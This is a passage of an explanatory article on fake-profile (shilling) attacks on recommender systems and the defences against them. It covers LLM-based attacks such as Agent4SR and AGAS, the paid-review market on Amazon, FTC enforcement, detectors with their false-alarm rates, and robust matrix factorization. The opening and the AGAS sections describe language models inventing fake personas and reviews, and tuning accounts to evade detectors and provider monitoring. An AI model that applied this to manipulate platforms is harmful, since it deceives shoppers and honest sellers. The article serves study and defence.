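Most of these attacks need a large sample of real users' ratings. A language model can instead draw on general patterns of who buys what, and it can also write reviews. Gu and colleagues' attack, Agent4SR, does this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Given only basic details such as the target product's title and category, the model generates a description of the product and a fictional person who would want it, with an age, a job, interests and reviewing habits. The program uses a second prompt to check whether that person would like the product, and starts again if the answer is no. The model then selects a varied group of these people. Playing each one in turn, it browses batches of items, chooses some to rate, and uses a record of that person's earlier ratings to stay consistent.

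Gu and colleagues tested this on three small sets of Amazon data: books (3,441 users), car products (2,700) and pet supplies (880). The number of fakes was 5% of the number of real users. The table gives the share of users whose top ten recommendations included the target, averaged over ten targets.

| Victim | Attack | Books | Car products | Pet supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | Best rule-based attack | 18.9% | 3.2% | 11.6% |
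| | Agent4SR | 18.9% | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| Neural version | Best rule-based attack | 4.4% | 1.4% | 15.8% |
| | Agent4SR | 5.5% | 2.3% | 18.9% |

No single rule was best everywhere, so an attacker who didn't know which recommender they were attacking would do better on average with Agent4SR. But against matrix factorization, a crude segment attack that used best-sellers instead of a real segment tied with Agent4SR on books and beat it on pet supplies. Agent4SR's clearest benefit is that it needs no rating data.

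The fake reviews matter only to recommenders that use review text. For these, Agent4SR mentions features of the target in reviews of other products. If the target is a large gaming monitor, a fake review of a game controller will praise how immersive it feels, so that the recommender links the two. On the book data, this put the target in the top ten for 1.12% of users with one such recommender, compared with 0.78% for ordinary generated reviews and 0.72% for no real review text. Fluent writing alone therefore added little, and the planted features added about 12 users out of 3,441. With a second such recommender, the figures were 0.63%, 0.56% and 0.58% in the same order, a gap of two or three users.

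Each Agent4SR customer acts alone. Nguyen and colleagues' attack, AGAS, adds a coordinator, also a language model, that assigns each fake account a role in every round. Some accounts test how the system reacts, some behave like ordinary customers, some promote the target, and some do nothing. The coordinator tracks the target's rank in the recommendations shown to its own accounts. If progress stalls or the site seems to be discounting the accounts' ratings, the coordinator slows the attack or swaps accounts.

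Nguyen and colleagues tested AGAS on six data sets against matrix-factorization, neural and graph-based recommenders. In the MovieLens test where PoisonRec reached 1.34% of users, AGAS reached 4.0%. On Netflix data, again with matrix factorization, AGAS raised an unpopular film's reach from 0.06% to 1.82% of users, compared with 0.63% for the best rival attack. All the attacks used the same number of fake users, but Nguyen and colleagues do not state that number for these tests. In a separate test of scale, they varied the number from 0.5% to 3% of users.

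The threefold lead did not hold up in another of their experiments, which ran AGAS and two earlier language-model attacks on the same six models. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS reached 4.15% of users and the next-best attack reached 3.52%. With Gemma 2 2B, which is small enough for a laptop, the figures were 2.24% and 1.86%. AGAS led by only about a fifth with either model, while using Claude instead of Gemma nearly doubled its reach. With DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, AGAS reached 3.95%, so an attacker loses little by avoiding companies that monitor how customers use their models.

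AGAS took about 24 minutes and tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) to get a target into the top ten. AgentAttack, an earlier attack in which a language model picks from ready-made fake profiles, used millions of tokens, and attacks that train their own networks needed hours. AGAS makes the fake profiles easier to write, but the attacker still has to open the accounts, which was already the expensive part in 2006. Against graph-based recommenders, AGAS also needs some data about real users, because it looks up what else the target's real customers have rated. The 24-minute figure applies only if the recommender responds immediately. AGAS runs for 18 rounds, which would take about four months on a site that updated its recommendations once a week.

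## Do these attacks happen outside the laboratory?

Like nearly everyone else whose attacks appear above, Nguyen and colleagues tested theirs, AGAS, on recommenders they had set up themselves. Good evidence shows that sellers on real sites buy fake ratings and reviews in large numbers and that this raises their sales. There is far less evidence about how fake profiles change the recommendations a real site shows to a particular person.

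### Three early incidents

In June 2001, Sony Pictures admitted that it had promoted new films with quotes from critics who did not exist. Lam and Riedl use the case to show that companies will invent recommendations if it helps them sell, although no recommender system was involved. They also mention eBay members who bought good feedback from other members to improve their reputations.

In 2002, Amazon's recommender suggested a sex manual for gay men to people who had looked at a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist, according to Van Roy and Yan (2009) in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*. Somebody had made the system treat two unrelated books as similar, as a segment attack does. Van Roy and Yan add that the motive may not have been commercial, and the incident looks more like a prank than a sales campaign.

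The third case involved a service that openly sold votes on Digg, a news site whose readers voted stories onto its front page. In 2007 the journalist Annalee Newitz described in *Wired* how the service had got a deliberately pointless blog onto that page. This was easier than changing personalized recommendations because Digg showed everyone the same front page, so the paid voters didn't need to resemble any particular users.

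### What Amazon sellers buy

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on the trade in fake ratings. Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". Between March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day. The average group had 16,000 members and 568 new review requests a day, although the same people often belonged to several groups.

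Under the deal, the reviewer finds the product on Amazon by searching for keywords the seller supplies, because a direct link might alert Amazon. The reviewer then buys it at full price, waits about ten days and posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. The seller refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

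These reviewers are real people in the United States with real accounts and a history of reviews, and Amazon marks their reviews as verified purchases. They are not *sybils*, the usual name for false identities that a single attacker runs in bulk. The sellers rent existing accounts, which saves them the expense of creating new ones.

To measure the effect of the fake reviews, He and colleagues tracked about 1,500 products on Amazon. Research assistants identified the products between October 2019 and June 2020 from posts they picked from the groups as randomly as they could. Most of the products were neither new nor badly rated. The average rating was 4.4 stars, half had at least 45 reviews, and sellers of only 17 had started recruiting reviewers in the product's first week on sale.

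After sellers began recruiting paid reviewers, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and the average new rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The higher ratings lasted only two to four weeks, but the products' better position in search results lasted for months. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. Some of the extra buyers were the paid reviewers themselves, and many sellers cut prices or bought more advertising at the same time, so these figures alone don't isolate the effect of the reviews.

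Amazon accidentally provided a better test. In mid-March 2020, it deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting fake reviewers just before or during this purge, and got little lasting benefit from it. He et al. compared these products with similar ones whose sellers had recruited at other times. Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. After recruiting began, the rank number of the 74 products rose by about 22%, while that of the others fell by about 16%. Sellers in both groups were recruiting reviewers, so the reviewers' own purchases are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

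The purge coincided with the start of the pandemic, when demand for many goods changed suddenly. The comparison accounts for changes that affected all products in a given week, and the gap disappeared when He and colleagues repeated the analysis with false purge dates four weeks earlier and later. But the result depends on only 74 products.

Sales dropped after the campaigns ended, and average ratings finished lower than they had started because more customers left one-star reviews. The increase in one-star reviews was largest for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began. Two months after the campaigns, more than a fifth of these products' new ratings were one-star. The ratings suggest that sellers mostly used fake reviews to sell poor products to people who expected better. Some economists had argued that fake reviews might instead work like advertising,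 by helping good new products get noticed.

There are markets for other fake signals too. A paper by He and colleagues mentions fake downloads that raise an app's position in search results, and bots that "view" advertisements. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged a musician with using bots to stream AI-generated songs billions of times and collect more than $10 million in royalties. Fake streams can earn money directly, so a market for them doesn't show that buyers are trying to influence recommendations.

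### When a fake pays for itself

An attack for profit makes sense only if the extra sales earn more than the attack costs. *Attacking Recommender Systems* (Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre, 2007) compares an attacker's gains with the cost of inserting fake ratings and concludes that attackers could make a profit.

Each extra fake account tends to add less than the one before, so an attacker should stop when the next account would cost more than the sales it brings in, even if more fakes would move the prediction further. A site can therefore discourage attacks by raising the price of an account or reducing what each one achieves, even if it can't block every attack.

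He and colleagues worked out the calculation for a single fake review on Amazon. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the reviewer's $25 and also covers sales tax and the PayPal fee, which brings the payment to about $27.40. Amazon passes on $23 of the original price after taking an 8% commission. The seller has lost about $4.40 in cash and a product worth $15, so the review has cost about $19.40. In general, the number of genuine extra sales needed to recover the cost is

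$$Q=\frac{1-\lambda+\tau+F+c}{\lambda-c}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the price left after production costs, $\tau$ is the sales tax rate, $F$ is the PayPal fee and $c$ is Amazon's commission, both as shares of the price. The formula assumes that the reviewer gets no extra payment. For two products that both sell for $25, it gives

| | Costs $15 to make | Costs $20 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one fake review | $19.40 | $24.40 |
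| Profit on one genuine sale | $8 | $3 |
| Genuine sales needed | 2.4 | 8.1 |

If the first product is cheaper to make because it is worse, the worse product needs less than a third as many sales to recover the cost of a fake review. That fits the one-star reviews that followed the campaigns. However, the formula leaves out the risk of punishment and can't predict how many sales a review will bring.

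The same reasoning suggests that push attacks should be more common than nuke attacks on Amazon. To post a verified one-star review of a rival's product, an attacker has to pay the rival's full price and gets none of it back. The customers the rival loses may also go to other competitors instead of the attacker. In simulations, the two attacks usually cost the same because the researcher only changes the target's rating. That is realistic for a site where rating is free, but not for one that gives more weight to verified purchases.

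These sums don't show whether profile injection is profitable. Everyone who opens a product's page can see a fake review, while a fake profile changes predictions only for people it resembles. But a film-site account that only gives star ratings costs far less than $19.40. The profit test also doesn't apply to people who aren't trying to make money, such as whoever paired the two books in 2002.

### What the law now punishes

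A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on reviews took effect in October 2024, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six practices the rule bans: fake reviews, paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, reviews by company insiders who don't disclose their connection, company-run review sites presented as independent, suppressing reviews, and fake signs of social media influence such as bought followers, likes and views.

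The rule covers some of what a shilling attack does. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) explains that a star rating without text counts as a review, and that the ban on fake reviews includes those written by AI. A business that buys fake accounts to give its product five stars could therefore be breaking the rule even if the accounts write nothing. But none of the six bans mentions using accounts that only click or browse to influence a recommender, or planting preferences in an AI assistant's memory, which some companies have tried.

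The FTC took no public action under the rule for more than a year. Then, on December 22, 2025, it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) adds that some letters concerned companies that paid employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

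The first named cases came in 2026. In April, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement sold to help children grow taller. The agency alleged that the company rewarded customers for five-star reviews, had employees post fake ones, and created fake social media profiles to praise its products. In May, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, accusing it of posting five-star reviews for local repair businesses that did not exist.

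The largest recent settlement involves the clothing retailer Shein. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported on November 24 that the company had agreed to pay that amount and to stop suppressing negative reviews. Shein did not admit liability. The allegations also covered shipping times, customer service and the origin of its cotton, so the sum doesn't show what review fraud alone would cost a company. In all three cases, the alleged deception concerned reviews and comments that shoppers read, not fake profiles meant to influence a recommender.

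*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) reports that Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a business interest in letting fake reviews stay up, but the Bureau has made no finding against the company. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) models how Amazon shoppers respond to reviews they may not trust, and finds that fake reviews harm shoppers, move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and eventually hurt the platform too. But according to a summary of the study in UCLA Anderson Review, quietly removing fakes costs a platform more revenue in the short run than the other policies the researchers considered. In the model, a platform would earn most by convincing shoppers that it polices fakes strictly while blocking only enough of them to be believed.

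### The trouble with simulated attacks

Critics often object that most research on shilling adds simulated fake users to public data sets. Van Roy and Yan said this of earlier experiments in 2009, then added simulated fakes to Netflix ratings themselves. Gu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues still used this method in 2025 and 2026, with more sophisticated fakes. Researchers have also tested attacks on live services, including YouTube, Google and Amazon, but those attacks forged individual users' own histories instead of adding fake users.

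Platforms seldom publish data on the attacks they find, so outsiders have little evidence to work with. Sherry He and colleagues had to send research assistants into Facebook groups to learn which products were buying reviews, and they could not see the reviews that Amazon blocked before publication. They measured ratings, sales and search position but not personalized recommendations, so their study can't show whether the paid reviewers' purchases also made Amazon recommend those products to shoppers with similar histories.

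Simulations can make attacks look easier than they are. In many published experiments, the attacker can read the whole table of ratings, while a real attacker would have to collect the ratings page by page from a site that may block automated visitors. Most experiments also leave out the operator's response. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products that He and colleagues tracked. But the average deleted review had been up for more than 100 days, and most campaigns lasted less than a month, so many sellers had already benefited.

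Most simulations also leave out how real users react to an attack, and those reactions could make it either weaker or stronger. On Amazon, disappointed customers left one-star reviews that pulled the average back down. But Lam and Riedl describe an experiment in which people rated items closer to the prediction they had seen, even when researchers had manipulated it. If that happens on a real site, a successful push attack could lead honest users to add high ratings. A simulation that adds fake ratings and recalculates the predictions only once can't show which effect would be larger.

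Even the ratings treated as genuine in these experiments may include fakes. Lam and Riedl worried that MovieLens could be under successful attack without their knowing it. The problem is probably worse for Amazon data, because paid reviewers there use real accounts and make real purchases. When Gu and colleagues added 5% fake users to Amazon data, the data may already have contained some, which would make both the "before" figures and the attack's measured effect less certain.

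## Can fake profiles be detected?

Lam and Riedl worried about an unnoticed attack on MovieLens because they could not pick out fake accounts from its ratings. Since 2005, researchers have built dozens of detectors for such accounts. Many work well on fakes created by a method the designers already knew, but attackers can change their method. When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector usually flags more honest users than fakes.

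### Scoring one profile at a time

Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir (2005), in *Preventing Shilling Attacks in Online Recommender Systems*, proposed a score for how unusual a user's ratings are, called *rating deviation from mean agreement*, or RDMA. Sundar, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Shilling Attacks and Their Detection Traits*, give the formula for a user $u$ as

$$\text{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_i\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{NR_i}$$

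where $N_u$ is the number of items $u$ has rated, $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of item $i$, and $NR_i$ is the number of ratings it has. People score high if they disagree with the average, especially about items that few others have rated. Those are also the easiest items to push.

Here are one honest profile and one fake from an average attack. The counts and averages leave out the fake.

| | Ratings so far | Average | Honest user | Fake |
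|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 400 | 4.0 | 5 | 4 |
| *Jaws* | 300 | 3.8 | 3 | 4 |
| *Grease* | 200 | 3.4 | 2 | 3 |
| New film | 10 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |

Honest user: (1/400 + 0.8/300 + 1.4/200 + 0.5/10) / 4 = 0.016

Fake: (0/400 + 0.2/300 + 0.4/200 + 2.5/10) / 4 = 0.063

The fake's score is four times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the new film. But the attacker can easily lower the score by having the fake rate 46 more films at exactly their averages. The total stays the same but is now divided by 50, so the score drops to 0.005.

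A larger attack is also harder to detect. With 25 such fakes, the smallest number Lam and Riedl used, the new film has 35 ratings and an average of 4.3. Each fake now scores 0.006 and the honest user 0.012. The honest user stands out more than the fakes because they gave the film a 3, well below its average.

Chirita and colleagues therefore combined RDMA with a second feature, the average similarity between a user and their nearest neighbours. This tends to be high for fakes because the attacker wrote them to resemble many people and because fakes from the same batch resemble each other. An attacker who makes the fakes less similar to real users also weakens the attack, at least under user-user filtering. But honest people with mainstream tastes have high similarity too, so this feature can't identify a fake by itself.

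### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier can weigh several features at once. It trains on profiles labelled honest or fake and learns which combinations of scores go with each label. Burke and colleagues took this approach in *Classification Features for Attack Detection in Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2006). They added features designed to detect particular attacks because general features such as RDMA had flagged many honest people with extreme rating habits, as Sundar and colleagues explain.

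One of these ignores a profile's most extreme marks and measures how far each remaining mark is from its film's average. A very small distance suggests an average attack. Another compares the marks for the suspected targets with those for everything else. The fake horror fan described earlier gave 5s to four films and 1s to fifty, a gap of 4 points, the largest possible. An honest person who gives a few 5s and averages 3.3 on other films has a gap of 1.7.

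Attackers can avoid these features too. They can add random noise to the filler so that its ratings no longer follow the averages, or rate the target 4 instead of 5 so that a program searching the extreme ratings misses it. According to Sundar and colleagues, such disguises may slightly weaken an attack, but a weaker attack is better for the attacker than being caught.

*RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested three trained classifiers against five attacks, from the random attack to fake profiles generated by neural networks. The best found 90–91% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 6% of honest users. The worst found 63% and flagged about 16%. Each classifier did almost equally well against all five attacks. A fourth detector, designed to learn from only a few labelled fakes, classified every account as honest.

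Real sites rarely have labels showing which profiles are fake, so researchers usually train classifiers on simulated attacks. *Towards Robust Recommendation* warns that the simulated profiles may not resemble the ones real attackers create. If the original data already contained fake profiles, the classifier also learns to treat them as honest, and researchers count any it catches as false alarms.

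### Finding the users who explain least

Mehta and Nejdl (2009) proposed a method that doesn't need labels. It uses principal component analysis, a standard way of summarizing a large table with a few underlying patterns. Analysts usually look for patterns among the columns, which here would be the films. Mehta and Nejdl turned the table on its side and treated each user as a variable:

1. Put everyone's ratings on a common scale, so that generous and harsh raters are comparable.
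2. Calculate the covariance of every pair of users. It is large when two people rate many of the same films and like or dislike the same ones.
3. Find the principal components. The first is the weighted combination of users that accounts for the most variation in the ratings, the next accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.
4. For each user, square the weights in the first few components and add them up.
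5. Flag the users with the lowest totals.

Mehta and Nejdl reasoned that fakes resemble each other, so each one adds little new information. Random filler also makes fakes easier for the method to detect. In the small MovieLens data set, the average user has rated 106 of the 1,682 films. A fake with 50 randomly chosen filler films shares about three with that user, so their covariance is small. Two honest users usually share many more, because both have seen the popular films.

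*Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) reports that the method was more than 90% accurate against standard attacks. But the operator has to decide how many users to flag without knowing how many fakes there are. That may explain why a detector of this kind found only 0–6% of the fakes in *RecAD*. For the three attacks where it found any, the published rates imply that it flagged only about a third as many accounts as there were fakes, so it would have missed about two thirds of them even if every flagged account had been fake. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a detector of the same type found 73–79% of the fakes from three recent attacks.

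In *Statistical Attack Detection*, Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009) found that fakes could evade the method if their filler came only from popular films. Suppose our average MovieLens user has rated 50 of the 168 most popular films, which make up a tenth of the catalogue. A fake with 50 fillers from that tenth would share about 15 films with this user instead of three. Its covariance with real users rises, so its total is no longer among the lowest. When Shams and Leith tried this kind of filler, the method's detection rate fell to zero.

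Hurley, Cheng and Zhang then built a statistical detector that could recognize the new fakes. It compares the probability that an honest user would produce a given profile with the probability that an attacker would. The filler that fooled the earlier method can help this one identify a fake. If honest users give about half their ratings to the most popular tenth of films, and each choice is independent, the chance that an honest user's 50 choices all fall in that tenth is 0.5⁵⁰, or less than one in a quadrillion. Real choices aren't independent, because some people only watch hits, so the true chance is much higher. An attacker can also mix in enough obscure films to match the usual proportions.

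### Looking for groups instead of individuals

A single fake profile can look like an ordinary user's, but an attack usually needs many fakes that promote the same item. Group detectors look for this coordination. One approach described by Sundar and colleagues divides all users into two clusters by their features and treats the smaller cluster as the attackers. This assumes that there is an attack, so on a site without one, the method would label honest users as attackers.

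Lee and Zhu (2012), in *Shilling Attack Detection*, mapped the profiles so that users with similar filler ratings lay close together, then searched the map for clusters. Other methods start with a rough list of suspects, check whether many of them gave the same item an extreme rating, and keep only those who did. This second step protects many honest users with unusual tastes, because their tastes differ and they seldom all promote the same item.

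Graph methods treat accounts and items as points in a network, with a line from each account to every item it rated. Some look for unusually tightly connected groups of accounts. Fraudulent action propagation spreads suspicion from a few known fakes to the items they rated, and then to other accounts that rated those items. In *RecAD*, this method found 18–34% of the fake profiles generated by neural networks and flagged fewer than 1% of honest users.

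The detector failed against a newer attack on recommenders that generate the next item in a user's history, much as a language model generates the next word. *AlignPoison* (2026) reports that when researchers set the detector to flag 1% of honest users, it found between 0% and 1.2% of the fakes, which is about what picking accounts at random would find.

Some detectors monitor the items instead of the users. A sudden run of top ratings for an obscure film is suspicious no matter who gave them. Shams and Leith point out that this approach assumes the fake ratings arrive close together, and that the results depend on the length of the time window. Amazon sellers asked their paid reviewers to wait before posting, which may help to spread the reviews out.

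Coordination among fake profiles is harder to hide when the attack depends on it. *IndirectAD* (2025) presents an attack in which fake users pair the target item with a second "trigger" item. A simple detector can score each profile by how often its pairs of items occur together across the whole site. In tests, promoting the target more effectively also made the fakes easier for the detector to find.

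### Profiles written by AI

Language models can vary ratings, reviews and personalities across fake profiles, which removes some of the repetition that detectors rely on. Gu and colleagues tested one detector that used labels and one that didn't, and both did worse on Agent4SR's profiles than on those from any other attack in the study. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), which presents another attack with AI-written reviews, argues that existing detectors are inadequate because they mainly examine ratings. It supports this with plots that show the fake profiles scattered among the real ones. These plots are weaker evidence than a detection test, because a program may be able to separate groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot.

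Newer detectors also use the text of reviews and the timing of ratings. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) combined a network of users, reviews and items with the content of the reviews and the time between each user's ratings. The detector found about 83% of Agent4SR's profiles and flagged 4.4% of honest users. Timing was the most useful signal across the attacks tested. Without it, the detector found 84% of fakes instead of 90% and flagged 6.5% of honest users instead of 4.1%.

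These tests may have been too easy. Swarup and colleagues let each fake profile include up to 10% of the catalogue. In their Amazon book data, that is about 15,000 books, while the average real user had reviewed nine. If the fake profiles came close to that limit, their length alone would have been enough to identify them.

A language model can also detect fake profiles. *SemanticShield* (2025) describes a small model, trained by reinforcement learning, that audits suspicious users with information about the items they rated. On two kinds of attack that were absent from its training, it found 97–100% of the fakes and flagged at most 0.51% of honest users. When Swarup and colleagues tested SemanticShield against Agent4SR, it found only about 75% of the fakes and flagged nearly 10% of honest users.

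Attackers can design fake profiles using the same features that detectors check. Nguyen and colleagues' attack, AGAS, keeps a risk score for each fake account, which rises when the account's ratings stray too far from the items' average ratings. It also checks how often the account gives extreme ratings and how many items it has in common with other fakes. The attack's coordinator uses these checks to decide which accounts to rest or replace.

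Nguyen and colleagues ran five detectors against AGAS and three earlier attacks. The detectors found 57–92% of the fake accounts from the earlier attacks but only 26–35% of those from AGAS. In the AGAS tests, though, the detectors did worse than guessing. They classified only 33–40% of accounts correctly, and the published rates imply that about half the accounts were fake and that the detectors flagged honest users more often than fakes. The low detection rate for AGAS may therefore partly reflect how the researchers tuned the detectors.

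### Why most flagged users can be honest

Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 accounts are fake, and a detector finds 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of honest users. It would flag 95 fake accounts and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about five in six flagged accounts would be honest.

In general, if a share $p$ of accounts is fake, the detector finds a share $d$ of the fakes, and it flags a share $f$ of honest users, then the share of flagged accounts that are fake is

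$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

The table applies this to the detectors above, assuming in each case that 1% of accounts are fake.

| Detector | Fakes found | Honest users flagged | Flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| Best classifier in *RecAD* | 91% | 5.4% | 15% |
| TH-GNN, on AI-written profiles | 83% | 4.4% | 16% |
| SemanticShield, at the worst rates in its own tests | 97% | 0.51% | 66% |
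| Fraudulent action propagation, on AlignPoison's fakes | 1.2% | 1% | 1% |

In Wang and colleagues' own test, more than 91% of the accounts that the best classifier flagged were fake. The difference comes from the share of all accounts that were fake, which their figures imply was about 39% in the test. Few sites have a share that high.

Swarup and colleagues also report a combined score, F1, of 0.825 for TH-GNN on Agent4SR's profiles. With a detection rate of 83%, that score would require about four in five flagged accounts to be fake. But the published detection and false-alarm rates imply that only about one in two would be, even when 5% of accounts are fake, the highest share they tested. The F1 score and the rates therefore can't describe the same test, and the rates are more useful to an operator.

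The share of honest users flagged matters far more here than the share of fakes found. In the example, raising detection from 95% to 100% would catch only five more fakes, and the detector would still wrongly flag 495 honest users. It would have to flag fewer than 1% of honest users for at least half of the flagged accounts to be fake.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same rates as the first and examines only the 590 flagged accounts. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it flags about 90 fakes and 25 honest users, so nearly four in five of the accounts it flags are fake. But the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because unusual ratings that trigger one detector may well trigger another.

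### The cost to people with unusual tastes

False alarms are more likely for honest users with unusual tastes. Suppose the honest user in the RDMA example had loved the new film and given it a 5, while its average stayed at 2.5. The user's score would have been 0.066, slightly above the fake profile's 0.063. Someone who loves an obscure film that others dislike can be indistinguishable by RDMA from someone paid to promote it.

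A detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest users overall can flag a much larger share of some groups. If every false alarm fell on the tenth of honest users with the most unusual habits, half of that group would be flagged.

The usual measures of recommendation quality may not reveal the harm to honest users whose accounts are removed. In one of Swarup and colleagues' tests on MovieLens, an attack lowered a standard ranking score from 0.224 to 0.170, and removing the accounts that TH-GNN flagged brought it back to 0.219. With 1% fake accounts, the rates they report would mean removing about 52 fake accounts and 248 honest ones. The average score can recover even if those 248 people now get poor recommendations.

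Other people with the same tastes also lose out. Someone who enjoys obscure horror films depends on the few people who have rated them, and a detector that flags unusual ratings is likely to remove those people. New films face a similar problem, since a rush of real early fans can look like a push attack.

Instead of deleting every flagged account, a site could ask the owners to complete a human check or confirm a purchase before their ratings count. That would be a minor nuisance for an honest user, but an attacker with hundreds of accounts would have to do it hundreds of times. It would do little against paid reviewers like those on Amazon, who could pass both checks.

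## Can a recommender withstand fakes it cannot detect?

Paid reviewers who pass every check stay in the data, as do fake accounts that a detector misses. A site may also choose to keep suspect accounts, since most of the people it would delete are honest. Robust recommendation methods keep these accounts' ratings but limit how far they can move a prediction. Some of these methods have reduced the effect of small attacks on well-known items while lowering accuracy by a few percent. But when an item has more fake raters than honest ones, the same methods can make the attack stronger.

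### Why one extreme rating counts for so much

Matrix factorization usually fits its predictions to the known ratings by minimizing squared error. If $e$ is the gap between a rating and its prediction, the loss for that rating is $\tfrac12 e^2$. An honest rating that is 1 point off adds 0.5 to the total loss, while a fake that is 3 points off adds 4.5. A rating's influence on training depends on its pull, which is how quickly its loss falls as the prediction moves towards it. Under squared error the pull equals $e$, so this fake pulls as hard as three honest users who are each 1 point off in the other direction.

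Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007), in *Robust collaborative filtering*, replaced squared error with M-estimators, which statisticians had developed for data containing gross errors. The best-known M-estimator uses the Huber loss:

$$\rho(e)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^2 & \text{if } |e|\le k\\[2pt] k|e|-\tfrac12 k^2 & \text{if } |e|>k\end{cases}$$

The penalty is unchanged for small errors, but for errors beyond $k$ it grows linearly and the pull stops increasing. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) tries three other losses, which the table compares with these two for $k=1$ and a rating scale of 1 to 5.

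| Loss | Formula | Cost of a 1-point error | Cost of a 3-point error | Pull at 3 points compared with 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $\tfrac12 e^2$ | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 times |
| Huber | as above | 0.5 | 2.5 | the same |
| Pseudo-Huber | $\sqrt{1+e^2}-1$ | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 times |
| Absolute | $\lvert e\rvert$ | 1 | 3 | the same |
| Truncated | $\min(\lvert e\rvert,2)$ | 1 | 2 | none |

How much this helps depends on the number of fakes. Suppose a film has ten honest ratings, five 2s and five 3s, and the system learns a single number that serves as everyone's prediction. Without an attack, squared error gives 2.5. An attacker then adds some 5s:

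| Method | With 3 fakes | With 25 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Huber loss | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Squared error, dropping the worst-fitting fifth of ratings | 2.5 | 4.8 |

Both robust methods help against three fakes. But with 25, most of the film's ratings come from the attacker, so a method that discounts outliers will discount the honest ratings as outliers.

Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl concluded that the M-estimators in their own defence did not make recommendations significantly more stable, although their algorithm could make better recommendations than existing ones. Their algorithm's Huber loss limits the influence of each fake, but an attacker can add more fakes.

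### A stronger result, under easier conditions

Archimbaud and colleagues built their three losses into Robust Discrete Matrix Completion (RDMC), a method related to matrix factorization that predicts only whole stars. They tested it on the small MovieLens data set, using the 939 films with at least 20 ratings. The fake profiles gave one star to the film with the highest average rating among those with at least 50 ratings. They used the average attack, the love/hate attack and a third attack whose profiles gave one star to every film they rated, including unpopular ones.

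RDMC's average prediction shift stayed close to zero in every test, whichever loss it used. The shifts were much larger for Soft-Impute, a standard statistical method, and for neural matrix factorization. RDMC predicts whole stars, which can hide small shifts, but the other methods still did worse when Archimbaud and colleagues rounded their predictions too. RDMC also starts from each film's median rating, which a few fakes barely change, so its robustness may not come entirely from the losses.

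Without an attack, RDMC's predictions were off by about 0.73 of a star on average, about 6% more than the 0.69 for rounded Soft-Impute, the most accurate of the other methods. On Yahoo music ratings, though, RDMC was more accurate than both versions of Soft-Impute, so any loss of accuracy depends on the data.

These were all nuke attacks, and they used only 10–20% as many fakes as the target film had genuine ratings. Fakes therefore made up at most a sixth of the film's ratings, similar to the three-fake case above. But a seller pushing a new film with ten ratings could easily create the 25-fake case.

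*Scalable Robust Matrix Factorization with Nonconvex Loss* (2017) reports that loss functions that flatten for large errors gave the lowest error on MovieLens sets of up to 10 million ratings. But the experiment set the existing ratings of 3% of the films to the lowest or highest mark and added no fake accounts. It also measured error over all films instead of the shift in predicted ratings for the attacked films.

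### Dropping the ratings that fit worst

Instead of limiting the pull of a badly fitting rating, a recommender can ignore it. Cheng and Hurley (2010), in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization*, found this more robust than M-estimators. *Recommending under Threat of Manipulation* (2013), a student project, provides figures for a variant that works like this:

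1. Start with random lists of numbers for users and films.
2. For each user, find the ratings that fit the current predictions best, and recalculate the user's list from those alone.
3. Do the same for each film.
4. Repeat both steps until they have run 20 times.

*Recommending under Threat of Manipulation* (2013) used a million MovieLens ratings from 6,040 users and ran average attacks on four randomly chosen films. The table gives the average prediction shift.

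| Fakes, as a share of users | No trimming | Drop 20% of ratings | Drop 50% of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 4% | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 6% | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| *Average error over all films* | *0.67* | *0.69* | *0.75* |

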